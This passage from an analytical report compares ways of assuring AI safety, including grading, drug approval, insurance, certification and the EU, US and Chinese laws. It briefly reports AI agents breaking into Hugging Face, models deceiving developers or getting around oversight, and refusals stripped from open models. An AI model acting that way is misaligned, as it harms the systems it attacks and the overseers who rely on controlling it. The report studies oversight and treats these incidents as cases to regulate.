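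The longer records showed that a large salmonella outbreak linked to eggs had hit Southern California before the restaurant grade cards appeared. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995, then fell across the region. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which hadn't had the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical method to other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. This produced an "effect" of about the same size, even though none of them had changed its grading policy.

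The other problem was in the method. Jin and Leslie used digestive disorders unrelated to food as a second comparison to allow for general changes in hospital admissions. The table gives the change in admissions after January 1998 on a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| Type of illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
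| Other digestive disorders | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of grading, which is close to zero. But the original method assumed that both types of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied it to these data, it replaced the fall of 0.19 and the rise of 0.09 with a single average change of −0.05. Los Angeles then seemed to have an unusually large fall in food-related illness and an unusually large rise in other disorders. Together, these produced an apparent effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

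In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food-related admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They reported that the fall was pronounced compared with central and northern California but not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. We would expect this pattern if the outbreak explains the fall, or if the Los Angeles cards had improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. In the title of their response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged the idea of an immediate 20% reduction across the whole region.

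Ho and colleagues make the stronger case. Their result means that the Los Angeles figures are poor evidence that grades have a large effect on health, though a small effect could easily go undetected in such variable data. A 2005 analysis by Simon, Leslie and colleagues found a 13.1% fall in admissions, but Ho and colleagues say it has the same problems.

Evidence from other cities is mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that linked the city's grades to fewer salmonella cases. It adds that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, which could reflect cleaner kitchens or easier grading. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found problems in how those jurisdictions designed and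 ran their systems. In New York, inspectors differed so much that a restaurant's grade could depend heavily on who inspected it.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers respond to grades still stands. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, supports it. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second warning.

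A simple label on an AI product could affect sales in a similar way, particularly if buyers see it when they choose. Making the label compulsory would also put candid developers at less of a disadvantage, because every developer would have to publish the same information. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a company that says little does not.

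But it would be much harder to show that the label prevents harm. Even with about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella cases a year in Los Angeles, researchers still disagree about whether the grades reduced them. Nobody could run a similar study on AI disasters that happen once in several decades. A regulator might have to rely on near misses and security breaches, which are more common but don't always predict the worst outcomes.

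A restaurant inspector can look in a fridge and check whether the meat is too warm. An AI grade would be most convincing for things an evaluator can check just as directly, such as whether the developer keeps usage records or fixes reported flaws on time. A single letter grade that combines these with a guess about hidden behaviour would make the guess look more reliable than it is.

### Approval before sale: medicines

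Patients usually can't judge a medicine even after taking it, because they might have recovered without it. In the United States, companies have had to show the government since 1938 that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. They test it on a small number of people first, then on larger groups, usually comparing patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether they may sell it.

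Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason that 10,000 clean tests can miss rare failures in an AI model. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to about 1 patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, the reaction could harm up to about 1,000 of them.

Drug regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug. Merck, for example, began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it worldwide in 2004, after a later trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then millions of people had taken it, so monitoring limited the harm but didn't prevent it.

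Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast this monitoring with AI oversight in the United States. They say the country still has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures and does not generally require companies that deploy AI systems to check them against the conditions of their approval.

Requiring approval before sale also makes people wait for good drugs that would have helped them. Officials may be too cautious because the people harmed by this delay are harder to identify, and less likely to have lawyers, than those harmed by a bad drug. To try to reduce the delay, the FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992 that help fund more reviewers. It can also approve some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence if the company continues its trials. Although companies help fund the reviews, they can't choose a different regulator if they dislike the result.

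The value of waiting depends heavily on whether anyone can withdraw the product. Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year and has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people a year. Another year of trials would reveal the fault. Without them, doctors would notice it after a year of use and the company would withdraw the drug.

Waiting leads to 2,000 deaths and prevents an average of 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so it isn't worthwhile. But if nobody could withdraw the drug and it kept killing people at the same rate for ten years, waiting would prevent an average of 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000 deaths.

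A drug company can stop making a dangerous drug and recall the remaining stock, and any tablets left in people's homes eventually run out. A developer can similarly withdraw a hosted AI model, but copies of published weights remain usable indefinitely. A regulator that relies on finding problems after release should therefore be much less willing to do so for open weights.

Drug approval would be difficult to copy for AI. Unlike a drug's formula, which stays the same after approval, a hosted model may change every few weeks. People also use a general AI model for thousands of tasks, whereas a drug trial tests a particular treatment for a particular disease. And a trial can measure whether patients live longer, but no comparable measure exists for a model's hidden tendencies. Requiring approval would give developers a strong reason to produce evidence, but the right kind of evidence may not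 exist.

### Design rules

The five cases support some of the rules below much more strongly than others. Rules marked "Single study" rely mainly on one piece of research. Several others rest on historical experience, which shows that something went wrong more clearly than it shows which remedy works.

| Rule for AI assurance | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body assigns the evaluator and pays a fixed fee that covers the work | The Gujarat trial by Duflo and colleagues; credit ratings show the danger of the opposite | **Single study** for the remedy, which the trial tested only as part of a package |
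| A second team repeats a random sample of the evaluator's tests without warning | The Gujarat trial | **Single study**, as part of the same package; works only for properties that the second team can measure |
| Evaluators earn more when repeat checks confirm their results | The rise in reported pollution when accuracy pay began in Gujarat | **Single study**, and this part wasn't randomised |
| A regulator is ready to penalise bad results | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution most | **Single study**; penalties are a likely explanation, which the trial didn't test separately |
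| Developers register evaluations in advance, so that they can't publish only the best | Credit ratings before 2008 | Historical experience of the problem; these cases didn't test the remedy |
| Evaluators compare test results with real use, and retest after a fix | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Strong evidence from one scandal; harder to apply when bad behaviour is difficult to recognise |
| Buyers see simple grades at the moment they choose | Restaurants in Los Angeles and San Francisco | Two studies found that customers respond; researchers dispute the effect on health |
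| Regulators judge a grading system by the harm it prevents, as well as by the grades | The reanalysis of Los Angeles by Ho and colleagues | **Single study** of one city, but the reasoning applies widely |
| Monitoring continues after release, and products that nobody can withdraw need stronger evidence beforehand | Drug approval and withdrawals such as Vioxx | Long experience with monitoring; the stricter standard follows from the arithmetic of withdrawal |

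## How AI buyers, insurers and regulators respond

AI buyers, insurers and regulators are trying several remedies that other industries have used. Buyers mostly ask for documents, insurers offer limited cover, and regulators require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The rules treat open weights, hosted services and internal use differently, so they could influence which one a developer chooses.

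### What buyers ask for

Governments publish their purchasing rules, so we know more about what they ask for than about what private buyers ask for. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to get at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers.

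This makes system cards an official part of purchasing, but the government wants them mainly as evidence about political bias. An agency could collect all four items without learning whether the model would help someone break into a network.

The European Commission publishes template contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that public bodies in the European Union can use when they buy AI. The fuller version, for high-risk uses, covers risk management, documentation, human oversight and audits of the supplier. The right to audit may be more useful to a buyer than a model card because the buyer can look for things the supplier left out. But the clauses are voluntary, and few town councils employ anyone who could audit an AI developer.

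Private buyers usually ask for security certifications, terms on how the vendor handles their data, and evidence of how the model performs on their own tasks. They also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if a third party sues. Large developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims since 2023, but these don't normally cover damage from a wrong or dangerous answer.

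Software contracts tend to cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and an AI agent causes $5 million of damage, the customer bears 96% of the loss under such a cap. A warranty capped this way is a weak signal of safety, because it costs a careless vendor little more than a careful one.

Some buyers want the right to run the model on their own machines. Open weights give everyone this right, and some developers of closed models license copies for a customer's data centre. The buyer then has to do the filtering, monitoring and patching, so a company that self-hosts for privacy needs to budget for that work.

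There is little evidence that safety documents change what buyers choose. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that developers can't charge more for careful work because customers don't see it and investors can't assess it. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% (about eight people) rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

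The survey is small and covers investors rather than customers. But investors have more time and money to assess an AI company than most of its customers do, so customers are probably no better at assessing one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also mention surveys by Bain and IBM, which found that firms that invest in AI governance can adopt AI faster. But Bain and IBM sell advice on AI, and well-managed firms may be better at both governance and adoption.

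Part of the problem is that buyers ask for a system card without saying what it must show, so a vendor can meet the request with a card that describes a serious weakness. Buyers would learn more by asking for something that could disqualify the vendor, such as results from a named test of the version they will use. They could also ask the vendor to report incidents within a fixed number of days, which would keep them informed after they sign.

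### What certificates test

**ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do or require the auditor to attack it. A certified company could therefore make Heron, the invented model that completes 72 of 100 cyberattack tasks. The company would need to show that it regularly assesses cyber risks, records the results and has someone in charge of them, but not that Heron is safe to release. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so buyers should check that it includes the product they want.

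**AIUC-1**, launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents that combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests for failures such as leaked data, harmful answers and unsafe use of tools. Companies have to repeat the tests to keep the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the standard, also works on insurance for agents. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says the company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

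Linking certificates to insurance makes sense because an insurer that certifies a bad product loses money. It therefore has a reason to test for the failures its policies cover, but not for harm that the policies exclude or that exceeds their limits.

Neither certificate can establish how a model behaves when unobserved, because no available test can. A certificate for a customer-service agent may also provide little evidence about the next version of its underlying model. Buyers can treat both certificates as evidence of competent management, and AIUC-1 also as evidence of resistance to known problems.

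Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared existing governance schemes and found none that combined basic governance requirements, independent evidence of good results and a clear signal to the market. They propose a certificate based on what a system does in real use. This would work well for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a hospital can count correct diagnoses, but badly for disasters too rare to appear in a system's record.

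### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary business policies still cover many AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that general liability insurance could cover a crash by an autonomous vehicle and that employment insurance could cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Many policies don't mention AI, and insurers call the AI cover they provide "silent". The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times.

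Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that one version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while a narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI.

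It isn't clear how many customers have lost cover so far. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will recommend that clients go elsewhere. A company that uses AI should therefore check at each renewal whether its policy still covers AI claims.

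Developers can buy some specialised insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a disaster. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. California's law on advanced AI defines property damage as catastrophic when it exceeds $1 billion, so that policy would pay at most 5% of such a loss. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

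Before offering cover, insurers often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate. The article calls this a de facto audit, and brokers say insurers could also require safeguards as a condition of cover. Even a small policy may reassure investors, because it shows that an outsider examined the risk and risked money on its judgement.

An insurer with a $50 million policy limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $60 million or $60 billion, so it has no financial reason to find out which is more likely. Policies with low limits can therefore encourage better testing for common errors while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophes.

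### Why rare, correlated losses are hard to price

Insurance works best when many customers face similar risks but don't suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $20 million would cover its claims in more than 99% of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a flaw in it affects them all at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has to keep $1 billion available. If its investors want an 8% annual return for risking that money, the insurer has to collect another $80 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

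According to AI Central, Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. He was more worried that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Businesses rely heavily on models from a few developers, so insurers can't spread this risk just by finding more customers.

Insurers also can't tell how likely a rare failure is. After ten years without a disaster, an insurer can hardly distinguish a 1% annual chance of one from a 0.1% chance, although the fair premium for the first is ten times as high. AI models would also have changed many times during those years.

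An insurer's losses from a faulty model depend partly on how the model is deployed. A bad update to a hosted model can reach every customer on the same day, but the host can withdraw it that day too. A flaw in an open-weight model may spread more slowly, since people install the model at different times, but it may also remain in some copies for years. Insurers should probably ask how quickly the developer of a hosted model can reverse a change, and whether each customer using an open-weight model installs patches.

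Some in the industry want the US government to cover losses too large for private insurers. This would help victims, but it would also let developers pass on the cost of being careless unless the government charged riskier companies more. To do that, it would have to measure how risky each company is, the same problem private insurers face.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

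The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

The EU AI Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights and other key details under a free licence doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the largest open models still have the full set of duties.

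People who alter an open model mostly fall outside these rules. Commission guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is substantial, which generally means it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The original developer should consider such changes in its own risk assessment, because the person who makes them probably won't have to do one.

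The Act is less clear about internal use. Most duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Under a recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, some purely internal uses are exempt, but models with systemic risk should always face the relevant obligations. A developer could argue that a model it never intends to sell isn't on the market, and the Commission could reply that the recital was written to rule out that argument.

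The voluntary **Code of Practice**, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers the whole life of a model and generally calls for independent outside evaluation before release. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to show that they do.

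The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can request documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

### Liability for defective software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

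A developer can therefore be liable for a hidden flaw. Because it is hard to prove what happened inside a complicated product, the directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

A developer that hosts a model is unlikely to succeed in arguing that a defect appeared only after the sale. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This seems to cover some commercial open-weight models too, since their developers can publish patches even though they can't install them on other people's computers.

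The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model would probably be exempt. But if a company gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid service, courts may have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity. A business that builds an open model into a product it sells can be liable for the product even when the model's developer is exempt, so it has good reason to test the model first.

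The directive also leaves out many victims of AI incidents. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't use it if an AI agent breaks into its servers. It also offers little help if a model causes damage while its developer is using it internally, because the developer hasn't supplied a product to anyone.

The rules may also take effect unevenly. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that Hungary was the only member state to have adopted a national law implementing the directive by June 2026. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, though Jones Day says a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones. A hosted model that changes often may therefore come under the new rules sooner than a file of weights that its developer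 doesn't change.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability law. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, so claims outside the new product rules still depend largely on national law.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model.

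The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both offering a model through an API and releasing its weights for download.

The law also covers internal use, which is unusual. The developer's framework must explain how it manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't see them.

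Under SB 53, a developer can disregard the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the law therefore doesn't let a developer use another company's reckless release to excuse its own.

The main weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to check whether it followed its framework.

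The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report it under this law.

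When a developer discovers a critical incident, it must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that in an average day. The fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold has to publish a basic report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

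### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws to create a market of qualified AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers some reason to commission an audit, though it won't protect them from every claim.

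California's AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from checking the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The ban begins in January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, and their staff may not assess anything they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. Audit reports must describe the audit's limits, which should help readers who would otherwise assume that the auditor had checked everything.

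Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 to set criteria for verification organisations and 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on the register. Until then, "audited" has no fixed meaning under these laws.

Neither law changes who hires the auditor. SB 813 allows the company to pay at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor can still hope for another contract. A METR employee told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising Newsom has since recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself, much as researchers did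 with the factories in Gujarat.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois, and New York's law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows California's law in most respects but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them. The auditor assesses whether a large developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

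A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage has several good protections for audits. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. It is unclear whether these rules would exclude a firm such as Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

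The audit's value depends on what the developer promised. If the developer committed to a demanding set of tests in its framework, the auditor can check whether staff ran them. If it promised only to "consider appropriate testing", almost any company could pass. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The fines are also not large enough to guarantee that companies hire a good auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with access to internal documents and staff would cost $1 million or more. In the first year, the fine for skipping an audit could therefore be no more than the price of a good one, though skipping it would also damage the company's reputation.

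Illinois also requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill's earlier text defined an incident in almost the same way as California's law, so reports would arrive sooner, but many near misses would still go unreported.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. The governor's office gave maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when it announced the agreed version in December 2025. The law also creates a state office to oversee developers but doesn't require an annual outside audit.

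### The White House accord and China's rules

US federal AI policy relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Company-wide controls could cover all three deployment channels, including internal use, but the accord has no legal penalty for breaking it.

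Insurers might give executives a strong incentive to act on safety problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives against lawsuits if they ignored a safety problem that staff had reported internally. The risk of losing cover could also discourage companies from recording problems, since the insurer could use a written report as grounds to refuse.

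China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services for people in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can order a provider to fix a problem or suspend its service, and impose fines under other laws.

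These measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so most internal use is exempt. Publishing weights also appears to fall outside them, though anyone who builds a public service on those weights in mainland China has to comply. The tests that accompany registration focus largely on banned content, discrimination and privacy. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses open models and loss of control, but it is only guidance. The separate approval that DeepSeek requires for publishing weights is therefore mainly a company rule, which DeepSeek could change.

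### How the rules apply to each channel

The table leaves out general laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime, which can apply to any channel. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks concerns systems the company was testing internally.

| Rule | Open weights | Hosted service | Internal use | Who checks compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes; some exemptions for smaller open-source models | Yes | Disputed if the developer never markets the model | EU AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
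| EU Product Liability Directive | If supplied commercially | Yes | Mostly no | Courts, after someone claims | Compensation |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes; risk summaries are confidential | No routine outside check; Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for auditors only | Rules for auditors only | Rules for auditors only | Government Operations Agency checks the auditors | Auditor can lose its designation or registration |
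| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Broadly as in California | State office; Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes; risk summaries are confidential | Independent auditor from 2028; Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | If the company signed | If the company signed | If the company signed | External auditor | None in law |
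| China's generative AI measures | Public services built on the weights | Yes, if open to the public in mainland China | No | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Correction, suspension or fines under other laws |

### Whether uneven duties push developers towards another channel

A developer could avoid some duties by keeping a model internal. California wouldn't require the public report that accompanies a release. Over a year of internal use, the developer would normally send the state four confidential summaries, but the public might not know that the model existed. The developer might also avoid some duties in Europe, and would face almost no risk of product liability claims there.

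Open weights have different legal advantages. A developer that gives its model away without any commercial purpose may escape product liability. It will also likely earn less than a company that charges for access, so it may stay below the $500 million at which most American state duties begin. The developer of a widely copied model could then have fewer duties than a richer company with a less capable one.

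Meta is the clearest example of regulation affecting a release. In 2024, it said it would not release its open models that handle both images and text in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. In 2025, its Llama 4 licence did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use such models directly. But Meta kept releasing open weights and only restricted where people could use them, and its dispute with regulators was largely about personal data.

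Other evidence suggests that these laws have little effect on the choice of channel. The American fines are tiny compared with the income from a successful hosted service, so a company would lose far more by keeping a model internal than by paying a fine. The California and Illinois laws also cover internal use, though they let companies report on it confidentially. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The US government's request to restrict GPT-5.6 probably affected that release more than any state law did.

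Moving to another state doesn't seem to help developers avoid state AI safety laws either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. The law firm made this prediction before the Illinois and New York laws took effect, but it is reasonable, since few companies would give up customers in all three states to avoid publishing a report.

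So far, uneven legal duties have probably affected what the public learns about a model, and when, more than how the developer deploys it. That could change if penalties or liability grew. European liability for defective products might already matter more than American fines, because a fault in a popular service could injure many people, and each would have a claim.

California is considering rules that would affect the channels much more strongly. The panel advising Newsom recommended compulsory testing by independent auditors, a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents and possible limits on using AI to design AI. It also recommended making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The limits and the disclosure rule would add some oversight of internal use, where a developer can currently do its most consequential work without telling the public.

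The panel also wants large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and that a developer could challenge the order in court. The recommendations aren't binding, and the state legislature would have to approve them.

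A host could comply with a shutdown order, but a developer that had published its weights could shut down only its own copies. If lawmakers applied the requirement to every copy, they would effectively ban open weights for the models it covered. If they applied it only to copies the developer controls, the order would not cover most copies of a published model, which would give developers that wanted to avoid the rule a new reason to publish.

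## Weighing the channels against each other, with a worked example

Legal duties have so far had little effect on which channel developers choose, and money, competitors and customers have had more. These pressures can push a developer towards a channel regardless of the model's safety test results, so it helps to understand them before comparing the channels numerically.

### Commercial and strategic pressures

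A developer earns money on every API request, but anyone can run published weights without paying the developer. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, treats the choice as a trade between income now and a better model later, because outsiders with the weights will also work on improving it. In the weeks after Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, language-model researchers became 40–140% more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Much else was happening in AI that spring, so LLaMA may account for only part of the rise.

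Releasing weights for free also attracts users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models by August 2026. Alibaba still earns money from Qwen by hosting it for customers who don't want to run it themselves.

Competitors' releases matter because few customers will pay much for a model that is only slightly better than a free one. Habibi studied 86 models and compared each with the best open model of its time on a 100-point knowledge test. A ten-point lead was associated with a 10–11 percentage point lower chance that the developer published the weights. The simplest explanation is that a leading model earns more through an API. But leading models may also be more dangerous, and the correlation doesn't show whether developers withheld the weights for profit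 or for safety.

Closed models' lead over open ones has been shrinking. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models in July 2026 did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. With a shorter gap, keeping a model closed earns less income and gives the public less protection.

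Publishing weights also shifts the cost of computing to users, so a developer that is short of chips can reach customers it couldn't otherwise serve, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. But those customers may need a lot of equipment. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its open model Kimi K3.

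Some customers want to self-host so that no vendor can refuse their requests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack using leading models on commercial APIs. The APIs rejected the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, which also kept the records inside the company. This is a single incident, and nobody has measured how often APIs reject such work. Commey suggests two remedies that don't require public weights: an emergency mode for identified responders, and a vetted model that an organisation keeps on its own machines.

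Theft weakens the case for both closed channels. If someone steals the weights of a hosted or internal model and publishes them, the public faces the risks of open weights, and the developer has had no chance to prepare for them.

Governments also influence the choice of channel. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Less than two months earlier, the same administration had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, a hosted model that OpenAI could have withdrawn. A developer that wanted to avoid government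 testing would therefore have had a reason to release its model's weights, which it couldn't later withdraw.

### What Meta and Mistral did, and why

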